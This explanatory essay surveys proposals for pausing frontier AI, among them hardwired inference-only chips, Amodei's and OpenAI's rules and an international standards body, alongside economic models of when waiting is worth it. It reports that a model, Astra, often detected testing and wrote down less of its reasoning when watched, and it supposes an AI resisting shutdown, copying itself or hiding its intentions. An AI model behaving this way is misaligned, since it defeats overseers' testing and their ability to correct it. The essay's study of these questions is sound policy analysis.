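In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that builds the pause into the chips themselves. Fithian and Holliday, who are both at Berkeley, are among its authors. Their "hardwired" pause would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years:

1. The United States and China agree to pause. Neither has to trust the other, but each must want a pause on condition that it can confirm the other is pausing too.
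2. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments enforce this through the few suppliers of lithography machines, optics and refined rare earths.
3. Inspectors register the vast majority of existing chips and check that nobody is training on them.
4. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.

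Eichengreen and his co-authors add that some training-capable chips might survive in "scientific preserves" under international control.

A chip can run a model without being able to train one, because training requires extra operations. To run a model, the chip reads the model's weights and calculates forwards to an answer. To train one, it must also work backwards from each error to calculate how every weight should change, then store the new values. A chip that lacks these extra operations is close to useless for training. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes the most extreme design, which builds one model's weights into the circuits to save energy.

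There is a commercial case for separate inference chips even without a pause. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, found that the arithmetic units of an ordinary AI chip run at under 10% of capacity while a language model writes its answer, because the work needs a lot of memory and little calculation. Buyers therefore pay for calculating power that sits idle. The obstacle to building chips for a single model is that the model is soon out of date. A pause would remove that obstacle, but fixing a serious flaw in a hardwired model would still require replacing the chips.

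The early years are the weakest part of the plan, because the old chips would still be there and, as Fithian admits, the tools for checking them need more work. He relies on the scale of the cheating required, because going well beyond Astra would mean diverting hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. Fithian says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, which fits the figures above if OpenAI has more than a fifth of American capacity.

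The plan won't hold for ten years if either superpower refuses to take part. Export controls could slow a country that openly kept racing, but Fithian thinks it would be much harder to impose a pause on a superpower than to reach one by agreement. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

### Does it answer the economic objection?

One argument is that the economy would survive a slowdown because existing models would keep running. This is a good answer for the public, which would mainly lose the benefits of later models. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today. Construction would also continue, because companies would still need to build and house inference chips.

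Investors would do much worse. Anthropic's third-quarter gross profit was equivalent to about $30 billion a year. If it earned that forever and spent nothing on research or salaries, the income would be worth $300 billion at a 10% discount rate, about a sixth of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. Sales would probably grow during the pause as more firms adopted AI, so the figure could be much higher unless competition drove prices down.

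The investment blog Continuations is more optimistic, arguing that a joint slowdown would be good for every AI company. It argues that capabilities are so far ahead of adoption that racing earns less and less while spending keeps growing. This is plausible for a slowdown of a year or two, in which companies could save on training and sell what they have, but hard to believe for one of ten years, given how much compute Anthropic has committed to buy in the expectation of much larger sales.

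The hardwired pause answers the objection that a pause would ruin the economy, though the stock market might crash when investors hear about it. Powerful people would still have a fortune to lose, and they would probably fight it. A long phase-out would reduce their losses, since companies replace most of their chips within several years anyway.

### What happens if 1% of the compute escapes

The larger threat to a ten-year pause is algorithmic progress. Suppose an evader has a fraction f of the compute that went into the last frontier model, and that better algorithms multiply what each chip can achieve by g every year. After t years, the evader's compute is worth f × g^t of the original amount. It matches the old frontier when this reaches 1, so

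t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, if 1% of the compute escapes, the evader reaches parity in t = ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years. If efficiency only doubles each year, parity takes about 6.6 years. The table gives the years to parity for other values.

| Compute that escapes | 6-fold a year | 2.8-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
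|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 17.0 |

The 2.8-fold column corresponds to an older estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses this estimate for his own version of the calculation in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). The estimate's range was 5 to 14 months, which means that reaching parity with 1% of the compute would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years.

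Slowing algorithmic progress would delay evaders much more than better inspections would. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, cutting the compute that escapes inspection from 1% to 0.1% adds only 1.3 years. An evader with 1% of the compute would stay below the old frontier for ten years only if progress stayed under about 1.6-fold a year. If sixfold progress did continue for a decade, an evader could reach that frontier with one sixty-millionth of the original compute, which is much less than one chip.

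That last figure is not credible, because a pause would probably slow algorithmic progress. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which require chips, and an evader with 1,000 chips must divide them between experiments and the training run. The big companies would no longer be spending billions on the problem, so there would be fewer new ideas to copy, and people working in secret cannot easily hire or exchange ideas with other researchers. Some improvements may also help only in very large models, which an evader cannot test.

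On the other hand, the models already in use would keep running during the pause and could help with the research. There is also evidence that reaching the frontier takes less compute than outsiders assume. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations. If a recent chip performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips could perform 10^26 in about four months. An installation of that size would be far smaller than the one in Texas, and easier to hide.

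The danger begins when the evader passes the old frontier, which could happen fast at sixfold progress. Only matching that frontier would not be a disaster in itself, because everyone else would be using models just as good.

Governments could tighten the rules every year, as Carlsmith suggests. But with sixfold progress each year, a limit of 1,000 unmonitored chips would have to fall to 28 after two years, and inspectors would be looking for a few cabinets of equipment. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining a slowdown for at least a few years, perhaps decently longer, but he has serious doubts about decades. Eichengreen and colleagues' "decade or more" also depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. A ten-year slowdown is therefore possible but optimistic, while two or three years look achievable if the great powers want them. Those first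 years would also be the most useful, since researchers would do the easiest safety work first.

### Why it is easier to stop than to start again

Somebody has to decide when developers may move ahead after a pause. Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for stopping and "green-lighting" for approving further progress, and he thinks green-lighting is much harder to organise between rivals.

Within one country, AI models can be approved the way aircraft are. A company shows a regulator why its next model is safe, and the regulator keeps the company's secrets. If an American company had to convince an international body with Chinese staff, those staff might need to see how the company plans to train the model. American officials would assume that the training methods would reach the Chinese government immediately. If anyone is running a secret project, the leak would speed it up, so the approval process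 would shorten the pause. A complete stop avoids this problem because nobody has to reveal anything to agree to it.

Sharing all the methods openly would solve this, but the leading country would give up its lead. Carlsmith also mentions neutral evaluators and AI systems that could inspect a model without passing on what they learned. Neither exists yet in a form that both governments would accept.

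He still wants a plan that does more than stop development. If the pause is likely to fail after a few years anyway, researchers have to spend those years learning to make advanced AI safe, which requires access to capable models. A country is also less likely to join a pause if it sees no way out of it.

Carlsmith's main worry is that restraint could concentrate power. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft without building any, but no such neutral body exists above the United States and China. Governments may therefore be tempted to merge frontier development into one international project, or to let one country enforce the rules on everyone else through military superiority. Whoever ran either arrangement would control both the limits on AI development and the most powerful AI. Trying to stop people from inventing new algorithms would be worse still, because it would require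 surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

He acknowledges that an unrestrained race can also leave one company or government dominant. A pause might even appeal to countries that don't fear rogue AI but do fear an American or Chinese monopoly on AI. Which danger is greater depends on how the slowdown is designed. Domestic licensing would give a state the kind of power over AI that it already has over medicines and aircraft, while a single world project would create a new kind of power.

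The other worry is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, either because only democracies slow down or because a pause gives the others time to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely, for example by training on their models' answers or copying methods they have already proved. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American developers' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

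This makes a modest American slowdown less risky than many people assume, even without a treaty. It doesn't help with a long pause that China doesn't join, because the benefit of copying is only about seven months and China would eventually pass the frozen frontier on its own.

### Amodei's five principles

The most detailed proposal for a law comes from Dario Amodei's second essay, of 30 November. It would bind every company at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles:

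- Companies must assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They must disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outsiders whom the government has accredited, must test and audit the models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block a release and even internal training or use.
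- Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
- The wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one becomes compulsory, and the agency can extend it.
- Safety and security standards rise with a model's capability, and the authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

Amodei rejects the ban that Sanders and Casar want, but the agency he proposes would have power over training as well as deployment. He also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz quotes him.

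An American law cannot bind Chinese laboratories, so Amodei combines such a law with tighter export controls. He backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Chinese commentators have noticed that this would preserve the American lead during the slowdown.

Amodei relies mostly on testing how models behave, and NDTV Profit reports that he thinks companies could get around limits on training compute more easily. Recent tests are not encouraging. Rodriguez recounts that around half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Amodei's rules, an agency could have blocked the release, but it would have had to decide from the same inconclusive results. A model's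 behaviour does not affect a count of the chips used to train it, so it would be sensible to check both compute and behaviour.

### OpenAI's limits and the argument over perplexity

A few hours after Amodei, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show it has adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

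As a yardstick they favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly text surprises a model. The model reads a passage and, before each new token (a word or piece of a word), gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

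The yardstick is attractive because it is a single number that falls smoothly as models improve and that a developer can measure during training. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who first proposed the yardstick on 22 November, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

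Kaplan's reply on 4 December included Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he was sceptical. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training on graded tasks. The last criticism is the most serious, because a company that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and use all its chips for reinforcement learning. The model would then get better at hacking or research while its perplexity stayed the same.

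Gaming is easier to prevent. An evaluator whom all the companies trust could test every model on a secret collection of text, measuring perplexity per character so that different ways of splitting up words wouldn't matter. A developer could still weaken its model on that kind of text by leaving such text out of training, but this would usually make the product worse. Perplexity could therefore be one of several warning signs, but it would be a poor choice as the only limit.

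It is still undecided who would enforce any of this. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman settled only part of this eight days later, naming no enforcer and giving governments no defined role. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not say how society would decide.

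### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager (2026), who works on AI governance at Oxford, thinks there is little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. He proposed in Foreign Affairs on 3 December an international standards body that countries could set up within months. The proposal develops an idea from Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who wanted to certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies.

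His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration. It examines whether each country's laws and regulators do their job, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks elsewhere then avoid the listed countries for fear of enormous fines. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

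An AI version would bind states. It might require them to make their companies accept outside safety tests, and to allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a means of stopping it. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that meet the standards. If a country didn't meet them, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany could withhold optics, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. The body would monitor compliance using data from the companies that supply computing power and information that leading developers agreed to share.

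Because laws are public, anyone can check whether a country has adopted the standards. Checking whether it enforces them is harder, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Blacklisting works in banking because banks need access to dollars and small countries cannot retaliate, but a body that blacklisted the United States would be asking its members to give up access to the country with three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do, but the threat of exclusion is probably not very credible against either. The threat would be more useful against a third country that tried to become a haven for developers escaping the rules.

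The table compares the four plans.

| Plan | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause | States, chipmakers and owners of large clusters | Inspectors whom both superpowers accept | They lose access to chips and equipment |
| Amodei's principles | Companies at or near the frontier | A government agency, accredited auditors and embedded evaluators | The agency blocks training, use or release |
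| OpenAI's limits | Developers that agree to them | Not specified | Not specified |
| Trager's body | Member states, which then bind their companies | The body checks laws, and national regulators check companies | Members restrict trade in AI technology |

These plans are compatible, and the simplest could come first. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank IFP, recommends developing verification technology now without committing to a slowdown. Under its plan, if automated AI research later crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Even someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary could support starting on the verification tools now, because they take years to develop and cost little compared with a data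 centre.

### How far governments have gone

No government has adopted any of these plans. In the US Congress, the closest thing to Amodei's principles is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. The bill would require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents and the risks of internal use, and it would give the government an emergency power to shut systems down. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that a single Commerce Department official would control enforcement while states permanently lost the right to pass their own rules. If that official did nothing, nobody else could act. The bill also doesn't require companies to bring the risk of catastrophe below any particular level.

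Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data centre moratorium would leave companies free to train new models on the chips they already have, using algorithms that keep improving. It would also stop them from building the inference capacity that makes the hardwired pause affordable. All these bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Treaties may do no better. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American protection did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That is a reason to reinforce an AI agreement by controlling chips, as all the serious proposals try to do in some way.

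International declarations have been weaker still. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He has no power to make them do so.

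Countries without frontier AI companies have strong leverage because those companies want their customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for India, Japan, Brazil, EU members and others to open their combined markets only to models that have passed safety tests and independent audits. A company could ignore one of these countries but hardly all of them. However, the rule would apply only to models that a company wants to sell there, not to those it keeps for its own research. LaForge and Orr want the group to have a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to the same article.

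## When is it worth waiting before a step that cannot be undone?

Even if the great powers can hold a slowdown for two or three years, they still need a reason to want one. The usual reason is that some steps in AI cannot be undone, so people should learn more before taking them. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. Their work gives some support both to waiting and to going ahead, because waiting can also do irreversible harm.

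### Which steps are hard to undo?

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a step that cannot be undone. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, the developer cannot recall it, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But such a step does not always cause lasting harm. Most of the thousands of models whose weights have been published did little damage and are now obsolete. Publication becomes dangerous when a model can help people do something that nobody can yet defend against, such as designing a pathogen.

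Unchecked recursive self-improvement is reversible at first, because a company can switch off the AI agents doing its research. It may stop being reversible once the AI can copy itself to other computers or resist a shutdown, and people may not notice when that happens.

Handing institutions such as courts, banks or armies to AI becomes harder to undo over time. In the first year, the old staff can take their jobs back. After twenty years, they have retired, nobody has trained successors, and only the AI may be able to interpret the records. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models once they rely on them, even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

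Some philosophers think AI systems might one day have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. If a company created a billion such systems and they suffered, it could stop making more but could not undo the suffering. It might also have no right to delete them. Saving them and switching them off would keep some choices open, but only if being switched off did them no harm.

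The worst case may be one group gaining lasting control. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the soldiers changed sides or a foreign army invaded. A regime whose soldiers, police and officials were all machines that obeyed it would be much safer from the first two, and if it ruled the whole world, no foreign army would be left to invade it.

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A delayed cure comes too late for the people who die in the meantime, and a country that gives up its lead may never regain it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early but may lose their chance to regulate if they wait too long.

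Still, the harm from a delay usually builds up day by day, and people can end the delay when they decide the harm is too great, which they cannot do with an irreversible step that has gone wrong.

### What is the option to wait worth?

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two 1974 papers introduced the central idea, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on whether to build on wild land, and one by Claude Henry on irreversible investments more generally. A planner who compares only the average benefits and costs, even one who doesn't mind risk, will build too often, because building destroys the chance to act on what people learn later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory it cannot resell gives up the option of waiting for better information, and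 it should count the value of that option as part of the factory's cost.

Suppose a society can take some step in AI now or a few years later. The step has a 95% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of being disastrous. Acting now brings a gain of 100 if the step is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is disastrous. Waiting reduces the gain to 95.

- Acting now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.
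- Waiting and learning nothing is worth 0.95 × 95 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 40.25.
- Waiting and learning everything is worth 0.95 × 95 = 90.25, because society then avoids the step if it would be disastrous.

If waiting reveals a share d of the bad cases, it is worth 40.25 + 50d. This exceeds 45, the value of going ahead now, once d is above 9.5%, so waiting is better even if research identifies only about one in ten of the bad cases.

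The share of bad cases that research must catch to justify waiting depends on how irreversible the step is. If the loss in the bad case is L, waiting is better when d is above 95/L. If people could repair most of the damage, so that L is only 200, research would have to catch 47.5% of the bad cases. If L is below 95, it is better to act now and fix whatever breaks, as people sensibly do with most new software.

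The low threshold in the example favors waiting, but the example leaves out three problems that waiting can cause. A rival may take the step during the wait, the wait may never end, or research may wrongly conclude that a safe step is dangerous. The table gives the highest probability of each problem at which waiting is still better than acting now, assuming the other two don't occur. The figure for the rival assumes that acting now would have kept the rival from acting, that the rival keeps the whole gain, and that everyone suffers if the rival's AI goes wrong.

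| Problem | Research catches every bad case | Research catches half |
|---|---|---|
| A rival takes the step first | 32% | 18% |
| The wait never ends | 50% | 31% |
| Research condemns a safe step | 50% | 22% |

The dispute over waiting is mostly about whether the delay would produce useful knowledge and whether anyone else would take the step in the meantime. People can disagree about both even when they agree on how bad a disaster would be.

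### Does knowledge come from waiting or from building?

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that people can learn about by building it or by waiting. Building teaches them more but is risky because they cannot undo it. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits. The best rule they find is a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This rule works reasonably well even if the regulator doesn't know what the company wants or how it learns, and it allows the regulator to halt development later.

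They judge that the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful models did not cause significant harm and building them taught people a lot. Amodei gives a similar reason for seeing no point in a pause at the time. But this argument works only as long as mistakes are survivable. Learning from the last few models was safe, but that is weak evidence that it would be safe to learn from one that can hack most of the world's computers.

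Acemoglu and Lensman instead model learning that comes entirely from waiting. Their question is how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous. In their main numerical example:

- There is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If it is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.
- Half of the industries using the technology at that point cannot go back to the old one. They suffer damage worth one to five times their output.
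- Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. On these numbers, the chance that one is still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

The best policy is to start with the industries where the least can go wrong and to speed up adoption as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

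A better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that its capacity for harm grows as fast as its usefulness. The second is that when future output is very large, reaching it a little late is a small loss compared with losing it altogether. In industries where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, a better technology should spread faster.

Companies left to themselves adopt AI too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That is a good argument for harms a company can afford to pay for, but a court could not collect damages for the loss of human control over AI.

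The 40 years are a poor guide to how long a pause should last. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, an assumption that favours waiting, and their model leaves out rival countries. Because the model also deals with use rather than training, it supports keeping AI out of courts and power grids for a while more strongly than it supports a pause on building better AI systems.

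### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how great a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In the simpler of the two models in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of running it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep running the AI as long as

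δ × v < g

In the United States, v is about 6, since policymakers value a year of life at around $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average person consumes in a year. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, people should therefore continue until v reaches 10. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, but how quickly depends on how fast the benefit of extra income declines.

If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, which economists call log utility, v takes 40 years to reach 10. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If the benefit of extra income fades faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), it is best to stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction along the way. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best never to start, even with log utility.

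Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when people first adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Money alone cannot justify much risk of extinction unless people's appetite for money is close to unlimited. With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite income would justify only a 7% chance of extinction. As Jones (2025) put it in a set of slides, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." Longer lives can justify more risk because they directly offset the chance of dying from AI, so someone deciding whether to accept that chance will care a lot about whether AI also cures cancer.

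Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so a cut-off of 4.9% doesn't mean that people should go ahead when the risk is 4%. If another year of research would reduce the risk to 2%, waiting might well be better, and Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the first much worse, because nobody would be left to recover.

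Spending more on safety research could make any delay more productive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, less than half of what four technology companies may spend on data centres and equipment in 2026. Jones points out that during the Covid pandemic the country gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

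### How much safety does a year buy?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, research on better models and safety research. The scenario's main numbers come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the company can delay by at most 12 months.

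Under Gan's main policy, the company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then develops its models along the original path, a year late. Compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, and the service they receive over five years is worth 13% less.

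Few companies would agree to that. But if safety research is as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of learning is enough to keep each company within the scenario's risk limit of about 1.6% a month. The cost to customers is then 4.1%.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep the risk within the limit before the rival catches up. Nobody has measured that productivity. The 75% is also a guess, well above the 5–10% that AI researchers typically give in surveys. Gan's model is most useful for showing that supporters of a delay need evidence that a month of safety research noticeably reduces the danger, not just a list of worrying problems.

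### The people who would die during a delay

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most developed argument against a long delay. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing if its development went well.

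In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk below 97%.

This compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger, the best delay is

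t = ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] / r

The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Here p is the initial risk and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
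| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The deaths are therefore a strong argument against waiting decades but a weak one against waiting a year or two. In this model, a one-year delay is worth the lives lost if it reduces the risk from 20% to below about 18%. Someone who thinks alignment research could greatly reduce the danger in that time, as Amodei does, should favour the delay even if they count only people now alive.

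Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, if such a system already existed, the pause would last about four months at a starting risk of 5% and about 16 months at 20%. If OpenAI's president is right about Astra, it may already be time for Bostrom's pause. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and abhorrent. "Accelerationist" is a fair description of Bostrom's approach to the years before such a system exists, which he would often shorten, but it is misleading about what he recommends afterwards.

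The main reply to Bostrom is that he deliberately leaves out future generations. He argued in 2003 that if they count equally, even a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a very long delay. He hasn't retracted this, and his new paper addresses a narrower question. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, which is a reason to be careful about leaving the decision to a few older executives.

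The acceptable risk also depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk in the simple calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. Existing models can also help with medical research during a pause. Bostrom accepts that if such research found an effective treatment for ageing, it would be reasonable to wait much longer.

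Even among people now alive, interests differ. Those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch of advanced AI and less time to wait for a safer one. A healthy 20-year-old has more reason to wait. A launch would affect everyone at once, so people could not each decide whether to accept the risk, as patients can before surgery.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, argued in 2023 that a temporary pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. His best example is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government extended it into a phase-out, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

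Barnett sees several reasons why a pause in AI development could be hard to undo. A company may never be able to prove that a model is safe, since a dangerous one might hide its intentions. People who fear for their jobs would want to keep the pause for reasons unrelated to safety. Bostrom adds that people can keep putting off a step they dread, like a swimmer who decides every morning to go into the cold water tomorrow. Barnett also thinks that as training gets cheaper, governments could sustain the pause only through worldwide surveillance, whose effects on society might outlast the pause itself.

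The last point partly undermines the others. One commenter replied that if a permanent pause required a global police state, most governments would probably give up the pause rather than create one. Barnett answered that about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies. Still, a long pause is more likely to fail through evasion than to last forever, because better algorithms help evaders catch up. The dangers of a rival and of a permanent pause are also unlikely to both be high, because a rival that keeps building AI prevents a worldwide ban.

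Some pauses do end, and Barnett himself lists the recombinant DNA moratorium among those that scientists or governments soon lifted. A fixed end date would help keep a pause temporary. So would a rule that work can resume once the risk falls below a stated level, which is easier to meet than a demand for proof of safety. But legislators can extend any deadline, and rival governments may struggle to agree on restarting. Barnett's objection is therefore strong against the halt that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, but very weak against Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, unless an agency keeps extending it.

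### What happens when a pause ends?

A pause might also make AI more dangerous afterwards. If chips pile up and algorithms improve during the pause, companies could suddenly train much more powerful models than before. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used for training doubles about every six months. If that trend and sixfold yearly algorithmic progress both continued through a one-year pause, the first model after the pause could have 24 times the effective compute of the last one before. Companies would skip the models in between, and the world would lose the chance to learn from those models' smaller failures.

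Chip purchases and research would probably both slow during the hardwired pause, since companies buy chips and pay researchers mainly to train better models. The pause would prevent most of the build-up of chips and research advances. People would also have had an extra year to get used to existing models.

Governments could also limit how fast companies move after the pause. One way is to use Gan's two-stage policy, though he designed it for a different purpose. A company that restarts a year late would have to follow its old development path, using an eighth of its compute for capability research, instead of jumping ahead. Inspectors would need to check that it wasn't using more. Companies would be most tempted to cheat just after the restart, when the unused chips could produce the biggest jump, so governments would have to keep checking well after the pause ended.

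## Why should reflection come first, and why should everyone affected take part?

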